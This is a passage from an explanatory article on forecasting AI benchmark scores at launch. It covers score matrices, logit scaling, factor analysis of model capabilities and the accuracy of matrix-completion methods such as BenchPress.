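# Forecasting scores on newly released AI benchmarks from the shared structure of existing results

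## What is being predicted when a benchmark has just been released?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence models, mostly large language models, and usually report each result as a percentage. New benchmarks appear constantly because models become too good for the old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models all score near full marks and their scores no longer show which is better.

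People who follow AI progress often want to know how quickly scores on a new benchmark will rise. They are mainly interested in the frontier score, the best score any model has reached by a given date. For an older benchmark, they can plot past frontier scores against time and extend the line. A new benchmark has only its launch scores, the results of the few models its makers tested before release. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, reported four: 0.50% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok-4.20. The frontier score at launch was therefore 0.50%, and these four results give little basis for forecasting what it will be a year later.

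### The score matrix

Other benchmarks have longer records that include the same models. A score matrix combines these records. Each row is a model, each column is a benchmark, and each cell holds the model's score on that benchmark, if someone has measured it. The invented example below shows scores in per cent, with the oldest model at the top.

| | Algebra | Coding | Science | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
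| Model A | 20 | 10 | 15 | – |
| Model B | 40 | 20 | 30 | – |
| Model C | 60 | ? | 45 | – |
| Model D | 80 | 40 | 60 | 2 |

Real score matrices are larger and much emptier. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public results for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the cells had a score. They merged near-duplicates and dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 23.3% of the cells filled. They would have dropped a benchmark with only four launch scores.

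A cell's score depends on the scoring rule and the setup as well as the model and the benchmark. In ARC-AGI-3, the credit for a level is the square of the player's efficiency relative to a human, so a model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 earns 1% for that level rather than 10%. The setup can matter even more. In one of the public games, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness, which is software that researchers add to guide a model. In another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the same harness. The official leaderboard allows no harness, so a forecast of "the ARC-AGI-3 score" is definite only if the forecaster specifies the leaderboard.

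### Four prediction tasks

The question mark in the table marks the only missing score, which is Model C's score on Coding. Both the model and the benchmark are known, because Model C has scores on Algebra and Science and other models have scores on Coding. Matrix completion, which estimates the empty cells of a score matrix from the filled ones, suits this task best.

Now suppose a company releases model E. Its row is blank, but the three older columns are well filled with other models' scores. Predicting E's scores means guessing where it belongs among those models. Running E on one or two of the old benchmarks helps a great deal, because the results show how it compares with them.

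Predicting scores on a new benchmark is the same problem with the table's rows and columns swapped. Models A, B and C have long records, but nobody has run them on New test. They would probably finish in their usual order, but the older columns don't indicate how high they would score. The only evidence of whether New test is easy or nearly impossible is D's score of 2%.

At launch, a forecaster usually wants to predict a future model's score on the new benchmark, which is harder still. In the table, this is model E's score on New test, where the row is missing and the column is almost empty. This is a cold start (prediction with few or no scores) for both the model and the benchmark, and it is the subject here.

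Before language models, statisticians encountered this distinction when predicting how drugs bind to proteins or which products a customer will like. Stock, Pahikkala and colleagues (2018) describe the same four cases in *A Comparative Study of Pairwise Learning Methods based on Kernel Ridge Regression* and rate prediction for two unseen objects as the most difficult. They warn that confusing the cases can lead someone to choose the wrong method or misjudge its error. For instance, a recommender system that works well for new users may do badly with new products.

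*A two-step learning approach for solving full and almost full cold start* (Pahikkala, Stock and colleagues, 2014) explains that when both objects are new, here the benchmark and the model, methods that factor a matrix into numbers for each row and column no longer apply, because there are no scores from which to estimate either. The prediction has to rely on descriptions of the two objects. For a benchmark, these might be its subject and format, and for a model, its release date or the computing power used to train it. The paper also defines an "almost full" cold start, in which one object has a few scores and the other is first seen when the prediction is made. Predicting a future model's score on a benchmark released with four scores closely fits this definition.

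Some direct evidence shows that the tasks differ in difficulty for AI benchmarks too. *ModelLens* (2026) describes a system for choosing among AI models and tests it separately on hidden cells, unseen models and unseen datasets, using a table of 2,967 datasets. The competing methods did much worse on unseen datasets. ModelLens itself still performed well, but its developers ran the comparison, which tested the ranking of models more than the level of their scores. A low error at filling gaps is still weak evidence that forecasts made at launch will be accurate.

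Forecasting the frontier score adds one more unknown, because the forecaster does not know which model will be the best a year from now or how strong it will be. The forecaster has to estimate both the best model's general strength on that date and the score a model of that strength would get on the new test, and either estimate can be wrong even if the other is right.

### Low rank, in numbers

Each score in the older columns of the invented table is the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark. The four models have the numbers 20, 40, 60 and 80, and Algebra, Coding and Science have the numbers 1, 0.5 and 0.75. Model B, for example, scores 40 × 0.75 = 30 on Science. These seven numbers are enough to fill all twelve cells, including the missing one for model C on Coding, which should be 60 × 0.5 = 30.

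A matrix has rank 1 if every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. With rank 2, each model and each benchmark gets a second number, and the score is the sum of two products. The second number might capture how much better some models are at coding than their general level would suggest. "Low rank" means that a few such numbers per model and per benchmark reproduce most of the matrix. A forecasting method has to estimate these numbers from the filled cells. In this example, it can use the fact that every model with both scores did half as well on Coding as on Algebra.

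Real scores never fit this pattern exactly, but models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted hidden scores best with a rank-2 fit.

Model D scored 2% on New test and has the number 80, so the benchmark's number is 2/80, or 0.025. Multiplying this by the other models' numbers gives scores of 1.5% for model C, 1% for B and 0.5% for A. Without D's score, any number for the benchmark would have fit. One launch score was enough only because the invented data have no noise and the new column is assumed to follow the same rule as the old ones.

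The scheme fails in a different way for the future model, E. If E is much stronger and its number is 130, its predicted score is 130% on Algebra, which is impossible, and only 3.25% on New test. Under this rule, a model would need a number of 2,000 to score 50% on New test, so no plausible model would ever get far on it.

### Why percentages need the logit

A gain of two percentage points means more near the ends of the scale than in the middle. Going from 2% to 4% doubles the number of tasks a model can do, and going from 96% to 98% halves its failures, but going from 50% to 52% changes its successes and failures by only 4% each.

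The logit of a score p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, is log(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of success to failure. It is 0 at 50%, about −3.9 at 2% and about +3.9 at 98%. Going from 2% to 4% raises the logit by 0.71, as does going from 96% to 98%, but going from 50% to 52% raises it by only 0.08.

Adding one logit at a time raises a score of 2% to 5%, 13%, 29% and then 53%. Steady gains on the logit scale therefore barely change the percentage score at first, then raise it sharply. The percentage gains shrink again near 100%, which the score never passes. Ho and colleagues build their statistical model on this S-shaped curve, reasoning that scores rise roughly in line with capability except where a test is much too hard or much too easy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also convert percentages to logits, look for the low-rank pattern there and convert the predictions back.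 They first move scores of exactly 0% or 100% slightly inwards, because the logit of either is infinite.

The logit scale magnifies differences near 0% and 100%, including those caused by noise. The lowest and highest launch scores on ARC-AGI-3, 0.10% and 0.50%, are 1.6 apart on this scale, the same as 31% and 69%. The leaderboard set has 55 games, and the first of a game's five levels carries one fifteenth of that game's weight. Completing one opening level as efficiently as the human baseline therefore adds about 0.12 percentage points, more than Grok-4.20's entire score. Three or four easy levels could account for the gap between the lowest and highest scores.

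On some benchmarks, the best models score close to the maximum from the start. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, and the top five answered 96% to 98% correctly in a single attempt, which leaves almost nothing to predict. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires consistent success over repeated attempts and closely related prompts, so how much there is to predict depends on the scoring rule.

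### Measuring a forecast's error

The simplest measure of error is the gap in points between the predicted and actual scores, ignoring the sign. Two common ways to summarize the gaps across many predictions are the mean absolute error, which is their average, and the median absolute error, which is the middle gap when they are sorted by size.

If five predictions miss by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 46 points, the median error is 4 and the mean error is 12. If the worst miss were 6 points instead of 46, the mean would fall to 4 but the median would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on how far the larger errors are above it.

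Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose medians because a few large misses would otherwise dominate their results. That choice suits a laboratory that wants to skip routine tests and can tolerate an occasional large error. It is less useful to someone forecasting a score on one unusual benchmark, whose forecast may well be one of the large misses. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) reports mean absolute errors for predictions that language models made from written descriptions of tests. Comparing those means directly with the medians in other work would be a mistake even if the tasks were the same.

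Measuring error in points can also make a forecast look better than it is when scores are near zero. Predicting zero for all four launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 would have given a mean absolute error of only 0.3 points, but it would not have shown which model was ahead or how soon scores would rise. Small errors also mean little when the scores themselves vary from one measurement to the next. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs with identical prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that changing the harness can shift a score by more than 5 points.

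### No trend line at launch

Companies face a similar problem when they forecast a product's adoption before launch. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, a review of research on durable goods, attributes the difficulty of such forecasts mainly to the lack of past data on the product. A benchmark's launch scores compare several models at one moment, so they don't show how the frontier score changes over time and can't determine the slope of a trend line.

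A new benchmark's makers can sometimes give it a history by running older models on it, but on a hard test those models tend to score zero. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. Both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. A trend line fitted to such scores is flat, so extending it gives a forecast of 0% for every later model.

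Waiting for a second frontier score does not help much either. If the frontier score is 1% at launch and 2% six months later, a straight line through the percentages reaches 50% after another 24 years, while a straight line through the logits reaches it in less than three. If the first score were 1.5% instead, a difference that chance could easily produce on a small test, the logit line would take nearly seven years.

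The forecaster has to bring in information from elsewhere, and one of two rival sources is the structure of other benchmarks' results. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) lists several methods that use this structure, including low-rank matrix completion and "observational scaling laws", which relate a model's score on one test to a few measures of its general capability. All of them work from overall scores and ignore which questions a model got right. They also need some link between the new benchmark and the old ones. Launch scores can provide this link, but they do so poorly when they are near zero. Ho and colleagues suspect that this makes their own method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which would make forecasts of later scores too low.

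The other source is a person's judgment of how hard the test is, based on reading the tasks and considering what current models can and cannot do. Forecasters in other fields also rely on judgment when they have no past data. Hyndman's *Key principles* describes forecasts of medicine use and spending that use it for newly listed medicines and new policies. Judgment needs no launch scores, so it is available on or before the day of release. It can also take into account facts that a score matrix doesn't contain, such as a scoring rule that squares a model's inefficiency. But people may not turn such facts into accurate predictions. In a small pilot by Park and colleagues, seven doctoral students who predicted scores from descriptions did only slightly better than someone guessing the average every time.

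## How many dimensions do benchmark scores have?

Older benchmarks can help forecast scores on a new one only if a few numbers per model account for most of the differences between models' scores. Since 2023, researchers' estimates of how many numbers are needed have ranged from one to eight. Much of the disagreement comes from how they counted.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs a score matrix without gaps, so the analyst has to fill in missing scores first. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Burnham keeps benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, converts the scores to logits, and fills each gap using the five models with the most similar results, giving the closest ones the most weight.

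Next, the analyst subtracts each benchmark's mean from its scores and usually divides by their standard deviation, which gives every benchmark a variance of 1. Twenty benchmarks then have a total variance of 20. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. Without that limit, doubling every weight would quadruple the variance. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until no variance remains. A component's share of the variance is its own variance divided by the total.

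Suppose there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same positive correlation, r. The first component then weights them all equally, and its share of the variance is 1/K + (1 − 1/K)r. With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, the share is 71.5%. As the correlation falls to zero, the share falls to 1/K, which is 2.5% for 40 benchmarks, 25% for four and 50% for two. A large share is therefore weaker evidence of correlation when there are few benchmarks.

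Even random scores produce some components that are larger than others, because some benchmarks correlate by chance and PCA picks the weights that maximize variance. Parallel analysis measures how large these components tend to be. The analyst generates many random tables of the same shape, or shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models, and runs PCA on each table. A component of the real data counts only if it is larger than the component in the same position tends to be in the random tables. The Kaiser rule, an older and looser test, keeps any component with a variance above 1. Because the variances average exactly 1, the largest component of a random table will nearly always pass.

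Filling in missing scores from similar models creates some agreement between benchmarks, so a fair parallel analysis would put the same gaps in the random tables and fill them in the same way.

### Factor analysis

PCA accounts for all the variance in the table, including noise and anything specific to one benchmark, whereas factor analysis is meant to explain only the variance that benchmarks share. In the simplest version of factor analysis, a model's standardized score is its factor value times the benchmark's loading, plus a remainder specific to that benchmark. The square of the loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that comes from the factor.

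*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found loadings on the general factor of 0.98 for a marketing exam and 0.57 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The factor therefore explains 96% of the variance in scores on the marketing exam but only 32% on TruthfulQA. The loadings imply a correlation of 0.56 (0.98 × 0.57) between the two tests.

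Principal axis factoring, a common way to find the loadings, starts from the table of correlations between benchmarks. The table has 1s on its diagonal because each benchmark correlates perfectly with itself. The analyst replaces each 1 with an estimate of how much of that benchmark's variance is shared with the others, extracts components from the altered table, uses the resulting loadings to update the estimates, and repeats the process until the estimates barely change.

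The remainder matters a great deal for a newly released benchmark, because scores on older benchmarks contain no information about it.

### One large dimension

In the best-known estimate, Ilić found that one factor explained 85% of the variance in scores among 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of mostly open models. Adding a second factor raised the total only to 87%. Parallel analysis supported keeping the second factor, but Ilić dropped it because it correlated at 0.8 with the first and had no coherent meaning. One factor also explained 85% of the variance among 88 models on GLUE, an older set of language tasks.

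The choice of tests probably helped. Of the 60 tests available, 57 were subject tests from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Ilić kept only tests on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more, just above guessing, and 19 of the 22 he kept were from MMLU. This filter excluded tests on which most models score near the floor, the kind a forecaster usually faces when a benchmark is released.

Ilić and Gignac's later published study used 591 models and 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the study's general factor accounts for about 66% of the variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the 85% figure to this study, but that figure comes from Ilić's earlier draft.

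Burnham's essay uses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These data are more varied and include tests of computer use, vision and research mathematics. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks that carry 80% of the total weight, the weights range from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

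Zeng and Papailiopoulos argue for two dimensions, partly because a rank-2 fit predicted hidden scores best, for both raw scores and logits. Rank 2 also did best on logits when they learned the pattern from older models and applied it to newer ones, using a few of each newer model's scores. These results show how many dimensions are useful for prediction, but there may be more. With more than three quarters of the cells empty, a real third dimension could be too faint to estimate, and including it would only add error.

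They also ran PCA on blocks of the matrix that had no gaps. The last column below gives the minimum share of variance that the top two components must explain, even if the scores are unrelated. This minimum follows from the block's size, because a block can't have more components than it has benchmarks, or more than its number of models minus one.

| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components | Least possible for two |
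|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 50% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 33% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 40% |

The observed shares are well above those minimums, but no block combines many models with many benchmarks. Complete blocks also tend to contain popular models and benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about unusual models or benchmarks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the matrix's missing scores with a rank-2 fit. The first factor of the completed matrix is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks load on it with the same sign. Filling in the missing scores could have produced some of that agreement, so they also checked the factor against the reported scores alone, and 131 benchmarks still correlated positively with it.

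### What the second dimension measures

In the ECI data, the second component is barely larger than expected by chance under parallel analysis, and the rest look like noise. It gives positive weight to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weight to visual tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's Burnham showed this list to a colleague, who recognised it as Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The component was nicknamed "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it are all versions of Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

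Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar second factor in their matrix. Four of the top five models on it are Claude models, and competition mathematics is again at the opposite end. But web-search tasks are at the mathematics end, while coding and long-document tasks are at the Claude end, so the match is only partial. Two of the tests at the mathematics end are competitions from 2026, and several at the other end are older coding sets, so the factor may also separate new tests from old ones.

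### Three factors, eight, or one per benchmark

Other researchers keep more factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues ran 60 models on 44 tasks instead of collecting published scores, which avoids gaps in the data. The factors were fairly stable. When the researchers removed 30% of the models at random and fitted the rest again, every factor reappeared, and its direction changed by less than 14 degrees.

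The findings of eight factors and of one general factor are easier to reconcile than they look. An analyst can rotate a set of factors, which changes the loadings but not how well the factors fit the data. Maimon and colleagues assume that skills are uncorrelated and favour rotations that tie each task to few of them. Ilić points out that such rotations mathematically rule out a general factor, because they spread what all the tasks share over several factors. The stopping rule also affects how many factors are kept. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to explain 85% of the variance together, a level that a single factor reached on Ilić's exam papers.

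Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six structures using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The structure that best predicted held-out answers had one general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks, with a mean absolute error of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. A general factor alone gave 0.23, and six unrelated benchmark factors gave 0.22. The margins are narrow, but if the winning structure is right, every new benchmark has its own factor that nobody can estimate from results on older benchmarks.

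### Why the shares differ

Scores on similar benchmarks correlate more strongly, so a narrow selection of benchmarks increases the first component's share of the variance. In Epoch AI's benchmark database, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. By the formula above, the first component's share in a table of 40 benchmarks would be about 80% with the higher correlation and 69% with the lower one.

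Filling in missing scores can raise or lower the share. An estimate based on similar models repeats what those models have in common and leaves out whatever was peculiar to the missing score, which makes the matrix look simpler than it is. A bad estimate adds noise, which makes the matrix look more complicated.

The spread of release dates probably matters most. Suppose coding and law scores are unrelated among models from the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each test. If the average on both tests rises from 20% to 40% to 60% over three years, and each year has the same number of models, the correlation across all of them is 0.91. In a PCA of the two tests, the first component would account for 96% of the variance, even though a model's coding score doesn't help predict its law score once you know the year.

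Epoch AI gives a real example of the same problem. Its results for METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, another benchmark in the database, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could differ more from those of other benchmarks.

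Krakauer tried to reduce this effect by splitting models into periods. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline. But the models in the first group were released within little more than a year, so a wide range of dates can't fully explain a large first component.

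Model size is another candidate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is mostly a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Kearns built an alternative statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect scores. This statistical model had no dominant factor when fitted to Open LLM Leaderboard results, and it predicted unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on principal components. However, Ilić found a correlation of only 0.48 between size and the general factor. Parameter count is a crude measure because it ignores how much data a model learned from.

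A forecaster can still use a correlation that comes from models' release dates or sizes, because next year's models will probably be newer and larger too. But the forecast depends on why all the scores rose together and whether scores on the new benchmark will rise with them.

### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI's Burnham offers two explanations for why models' abilities rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, and they rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on them all. Past scores would look much the same in both worlds.

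Psychologists have long faced a similar ambiguity with people's test scores. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical fact that scores correlate from the claim that a single mental capacity causes the correlation. Scores would also correlate if the tests drew on overlapping sets of many small abilities.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts for an unusual new benchmark. If the deep explanation is right, scores on it will rise with general capability, and a forecaster can predict them from older benchmarks. If the contingent explanation is right, scores could stay near the floor through several generations of stronger models, then climb quickly once developers collect suitable training data. Older scores would give little idea of when that might happen.

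Epoch AI's Burnham proposes checking whether an unusual, uncontaminated test correlates with the general dimension, but sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do badly also tend to attract the most attention, so the well-known new benchmarks are a biased sample. Burnham counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

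### Giving every model the same training

A more direct approach is to give every model the same preparation and see what differences remain. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 models under 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that came with training questions. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, 1,464 copies in all, and then tested each copy on that benchmark.

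With this training, the first component explained 85% of the variance, up from 69%, and the second explained 7%, down from 13%. Among models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the first component's share rose from 73% to 93%, which makes that matrix nearly rank 1. Benchmarks also ranked models more similarly. The average Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 87% of the time, up from 76%.

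Zhang and colleagues suspect that the smaller components reflect how much each model had already trained on a given kind of task. If so, both of Burnham's worlds are partly right. A model's score would depend on a single dimension, which largely determines how well it does after preparing for a task, and on how much its developers chose to prepare it before release. Benchmark forecasts have to account for both because they predict the scores of models as released.

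The missing preparation may be small. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on one example from a benchmark and then applies reinforcement learning to the remaining questions. This made the model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more similar. If so little training is enough, scores on an unfamiliar test could jump soon after developers start preparing for it.

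It is less clear how far this extends to the strongest models and newest tests. The 61 models were small. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice, and each had at least 1,000 training examples, which many newer benchmarks lack. Models trained with more computing power also scored higher on the first component. The near-rank-1 result might therefore show mainly that larger models learn better from the same examples, which would fit Kearns's argument about size.

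### When people take the same tests

All these analyses compare models only with other models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, but close to chance on GPQA. Many models do the opposite, so no single capability number can rank people and models correctly on both benchmarks.

A 2026 extension of the ECI uses four axes and adds nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. The axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version fitted to the same benchmarks.

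This doesn't establish that the true number is four. Only 6% of the matrix had scores, about six per test-taker, and repeated fits produced different axes until the developers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill and that each release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten fits placed the human groups differently. Nobody has run the newest models on the tests that mainly define the question-answering axis, so their positions on that axis come from these assumptions.

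The human results show that the main dimension depends on who takes the tests. Human scores also have a large first component, typically 40% to 60% of the variance according to Krakauer, but people and models find different tests hard. A factor estimated from today's models may therefore fit later ones poorly if developers build them differently. For a new puzzle benchmark that people find easy, a forecaster would probably do better to start from models' results on older puzzles than from their overall capability index. We can't use the human results to choose between the deep and contingent explanations, because people and models differ in much more than what they have practised.

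## How does matrix completion predict a missing score, and how accurately?

The most thorough test of matrix completion on recent models is BenchPress, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos built for their matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They designed it for laboratories that want to skip some evaluations, so most of their tests involve benchmarks that already have many scores.

### The BenchPress recipe

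BenchPress first converts percentage scores to logits. It doesn't convert scores from the few benchmarks that use other scales, such as the Codeforces programming rating. It then standardizes each benchmark's column using the mean and standard deviation of its visible scores. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above that benchmark's average, however hard the benchmark is.

In this standardized table, the prediction for model i on benchmark j is

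x̂ᵢⱼ = μ + (aᵢ − μ) + (bⱼ − μ) + uᵢ₁vⱼ₁ + uᵢ₂vⱼ₂

Here x̂ᵢⱼ is the predicted standardized score, μ is the mean of all visible values, aᵢ is the mean of model i's visible values and bⱼ is the mean of benchmark j's. The terms in brackets are the offsets, which are how far the model's mean and the benchmark's mean are above or below μ. The last two terms are the rank-2 correction. Each model has two numbers, uᵢ₁ and uᵢ₂, and each benchmark has two, vⱼ₁ and vⱼ₂. Their products raise or lower the prediction when a model is better or worse at a kind of test than its average suggests.

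Standardizing gives every column a mean of zero, so bⱼ and μ are both zero and the prediction is aᵢ plus the correction. BenchPress then multiplies the prediction by the benchmark's stored standard deviation, adds back the stored mean, and converts the resulting logit to a percentage.

Suppose a model averages 0.8 on the benchmarks it has taken, its two numbers are 0.5 and −0.3, and the target benchmark's are 0.4 and 0.2. The correction is 0.5 × 0.4 + (−0.3) × 0.2 = 0.14, so the standardized prediction is 0.8 + 0.14 = 0.94. If the benchmark's logits have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the predicted logit is 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.94 = 1.53, which corresponds to a score of 82%. Without the correction, the predicted score would be 80%.

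BenchPress computes the means directly from the data, then searches for the u's and v's that minimize the sum of squared errors over the filled cells plus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared u's and v's. The penalty matters most for models with few scores. Two free numbers could fit two or three scores almost perfectly but give wild predictions elsewhere, so the penalty pulls the correction towards zero unless the data clearly support it.

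Solving for the u's and v's together is hard because they multiply each other, so alternating least squares solves for one set at a time. It starts with random v's, holds them fixed, and finds each model's two u's with a small regression on that model's visible scores. It then fixes the u's and solves for each benchmark's v's in the same way, repeating the two steps until the values stop changing much. Different random starts can lead to different answers, so BenchPress averages the results from ten starts.

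One weakness is that aᵢ depends on which benchmarks a model has been tested on. Developers often run hard new benchmarks only on strong models, so an average score on one of them is a good result. A strong model tested mostly on such benchmarks can have an aᵢ near zero, and the correction then has to compensate for this underestimate.

### Other ways to fill the gaps

Soft-Impute, the method behind much of the rank-2 evidence, has no offsets. It fills every gap with a first guess, finds the best rank-2 approximation of the whole table, and copies the approximated values into the gaps, leaving the measured scores unchanged. It repeats the last two steps until the guesses stop changing.

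Probabilistic matrix factorization (PMF) also predicts a score from products of row and column numbers. It assumes that these numbers come from normal distributions centred on zero, which in practice has the same effect as BenchPress's penalty. It has no offsets either, so the numbers have to represent a model's general level as well as its particular strengths and weaknesses.

Per-benchmark regression predicts scores on a target benchmark directly from other benchmarks, without looking for factors. It finds up to seven benchmarks that predict the target well, fits a straight line for each and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the better-fitting lines. Each of these benchmarks must have at least five models in common with the target, so the method would leave every missing cell blank for a benchmark released with four scores. It also leaves a cell blank if the model has taken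 none of the chosen benchmarks. Per-model regression works the same way with models and benchmarks swapped, and also leaves blanks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared twelve methods, each with seven ways of rescaling the scores. The table shows how the methods above performed on scores converted to logits, with the benchmark's average as a baseline.

| Method | Median error (points) | Hidden cells predicted |
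|---|---|---|
| BenchPress | 4.63 | 100% |
| Per-benchmark regression | 4.69 | 79% |
| Per-model regression | 4.69 | 72% |
| Soft-Impute | 5.10 | 100% |
| PMF | 8.16 | 100% |
| Benchmark's average | 10.04 | 100% |

The regressions look almost as accurate as BenchPress, but their median errors exclude the cells they left blank, which are probably harder to predict. Using logits instead of raw percentages also lowered the BenchPress method's median error from 5.95 to 5.20 points on the cells used to choose the settings.

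### Filling random gaps

To get the figure of 4.6 points, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's known scores, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this with different random splits. This tests the easiest of the four prediction tasks, in which both the model and the benchmark are already in the table. The models had 31 scores on average, so a typical model still had about 15 visible.

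The median error of 4.6 points is less than half the error from guessing each benchmark's average, but individual predictions can be much further off. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also calculated intervals meant to contain the true score 90% of the time. These were about 27 points wide, so a prediction of 60% would have a range of roughly 46% to 74%.

BenchPress was better at ordering models. It put 83.8% of all model pairs on a benchmark in the right order, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points. It was less good at identifying the leaders, finding 72.4% of the models in the top tenth of a typical benchmark. All three figures are higher because the completed rankings still included the true scores it had been given.

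The method also worked on other collections of results. The median error was 4.43 points on a larger August 2026 version of the matrix, 2.87 on the public leaderboard HELM, and 2.89 on Every Eval Ever, a shared repository of evaluations. The HELM result is less impressive because guessing each benchmark's median gave an error of only 4.12 there.

### New models with a few scores

A laboratory with a new model could run a handful of benchmarks and use BenchPress to predict its scores on the others. To choose them, Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with none and repeatedly added the benchmark that reduced the error most. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions), Codeforces, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and ARC-AGI-1. With only these scores visible for the target model, the median error was 3.93 points. A cheaper set, which replaced the costlier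 tests with Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026, gave a median error of 4.55 points.

This resembles the task of predicting a new model's scores on old benchmarks, but 3.93 is an optimistic estimate of the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same matrix on which they measured the error, and they caution that the result doesn't show how well those five would work on other data. The rest of the matrix also included models released after the target model. They also counted the revealed scores as predictions with zero error, which lowers the median error.

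Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, selected benchmarks using one group of models and predicted the scores of a separate group, on 11 score matrices. The predictor, which is simpler than BenchPress, estimates the correlations between benchmarks from the first group, then uses them in a linear regression to predict each remaining benchmark from the selected ones.

Smola mainly asked how to choose the benchmarks. Methods borrowed from sensor placement pick the benchmarks that carry the most information, but these aren't always the most useful for predicting other scores. Suppose there are three nearly identical chemistry tests and a fourth test that correlates with none of them. After choosing a chemistry test, a rule that maximizes entropy (joint uncertainty) picks the unrelated test because its score is the hardest to guess, even though that score doesn't help predict any of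 the others.

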